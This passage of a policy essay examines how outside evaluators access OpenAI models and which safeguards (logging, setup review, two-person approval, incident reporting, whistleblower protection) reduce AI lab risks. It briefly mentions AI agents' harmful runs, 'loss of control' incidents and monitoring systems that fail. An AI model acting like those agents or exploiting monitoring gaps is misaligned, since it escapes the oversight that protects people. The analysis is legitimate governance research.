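Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessment team. Some power of this kind is necessary, since no company should have to give unreleased models to someone who has stolen data before. But it also lets a company turn away a persistent critic and call it a security decision. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the security concern was real, because the company can say that explaining its reasons would reveal sensitive information.

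The choice of assessors suggests that OpenAI hasn't simply excluded critics, since METR had already helped write an unflattering report about the Hugging Face attack. But a company can also weaken criticism after giving a critic access. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

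These terms are better than a simple right of veto because readers will at least know that something is missing, but OpenAI still judges what is confidential. Suppose an assessor finds that a monitoring system fails in a certain situation. Publishing the details could help an attacker, and it would also embarrass the company. If OpenAI redacted them, only the company would know which reason mattered more.

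Someone outside the company could settle such disputes. An evaluator could choose its own staff, and the company could object only on grounds listed in advance, such as a conviction for theft or a job with a competitor. A third party that both trusted would review the evidence and decide any disagreement. Biodefense works a little like this. Laboratories choose whom to hire, but the government decides who counts as a security risk under the law and who may handle dangerous germs, and it hears appeals.

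Governments have interests of their own, though, as the White House showed when it asked companies to make British testers wait for new models. An international body would depend less on any one government, but it would need the companies to cooperate. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a joint research project that would bring leading safety researchers together and give them computing power and advanced models. They expected that the project might struggle to get adequate access to the models, and worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building them.

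For now, embedded evaluation is mostly voluntary, and each company negotiates its own terms. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its program as support for the White House accord it signed in September, which calls for independent assessments. The accord adds some political pressure, but nobody can use it to force a company to admit a particular evaluator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

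### Which safeguards also prevent honest mistakes?

Tiered access reduces accidents only by limiting how many people can cause them. People who keep access can still set up a test badly. Several ordinary precautions guard against both carelessness and malice, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

**Logging.** Of the limits on access, logging has the strongest evidence from AI itself. Anthropic found its six harmful runs because it had logged them, and outside investigators used the messages of OpenAI's agents to reconstruct what the agents had done. But logs can help stop an incident only if someone watches them as they come in or software raises an alarm. Anthropic's earliest harmful runs took place in April, and nobody looked for them until July.

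Logging can also hinder independent research. Uuk and colleagues list it among the barriers that vetted researcher access should limit, because a company that records every question can see what a critic is working on before she publishes. A third party could hold the logs and open them only if there were signs of misuse.

**Reviewing test setups.** The open internet connections in Irregular's tests are good evidence, though only in hindsight, that a specific check would have helped. No company seems to have compared the accident rates of reviewed and unreviewed tests. Depending on the kind of harm, 63% to 83% of the surveyed experts agreed that having outsiders assess how companies test for dangerous abilities would reduce risk.

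**Requiring a second person's approval** is an idea from fields such as banking, where one employee often can't send a large payment alone. It also applies the principle of conformity on a small scale, because an optimistic researcher can't act until someone else agrees. Suppose 1 in 20 test setups has a dangerous fault and a careful reviewer misses a fifth of the faults. Then 1 in 100 tests goes ahead with a fault. If the reviewer approves half of the setups without looking, the rate rises to 3 in 100.

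There is little evidence on how well requiring two people to make critical decisions works in AI. Before the main survey, 15 people at a conference rated 37 measures, and this was among the five they rated lowest, though 15 people are too few to settle the matter. One of them objected that the measure fails "if two individuals not properly vetted". That is a fair point about collusion, but to catch honest mistakes, the second person needs to be attentive more than trustworthy.

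Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the broadest support in the main survey. Between 70% and 91% of the experts agreed that it would reduce risk, and several compared it to reporting in aviation, where people learn from near misses as well as crashes. There is now some evidence from AI too, since OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to look for similar problems and find them.

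In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A company that sees a competitor sued over its incidents may record fewer of its own. But without any legal consequences, it might have less reason to prevent them. One compromise would be to punish companies much more severely for incidents they hide than for those they report.

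**Protected channels for concerns.** Most big employers have a way to report wrongdoing in confidence. Between 66% and 75% of the experts thought protecting whistleblowers would reduce AI risks. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) promises to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024, and says employees have the right to report to government agencies. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published theirs.

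Employees may not trust even a good policy. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October worked under this policy, and they say their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to talk to outside experts. The promise also depends on employees acting in good faith, so, much like vetted researchers, they can't be sure who will judge their motives.

Embedded evaluators could give worried employees someone else to raise concerns with, but the terms of Apollo's assessment make this difficult. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI may want this rule to prevent leaks, but it could still let any employee speak to the assessors in confidence about a safety problem and limit what the assessors may repeat about model designs.
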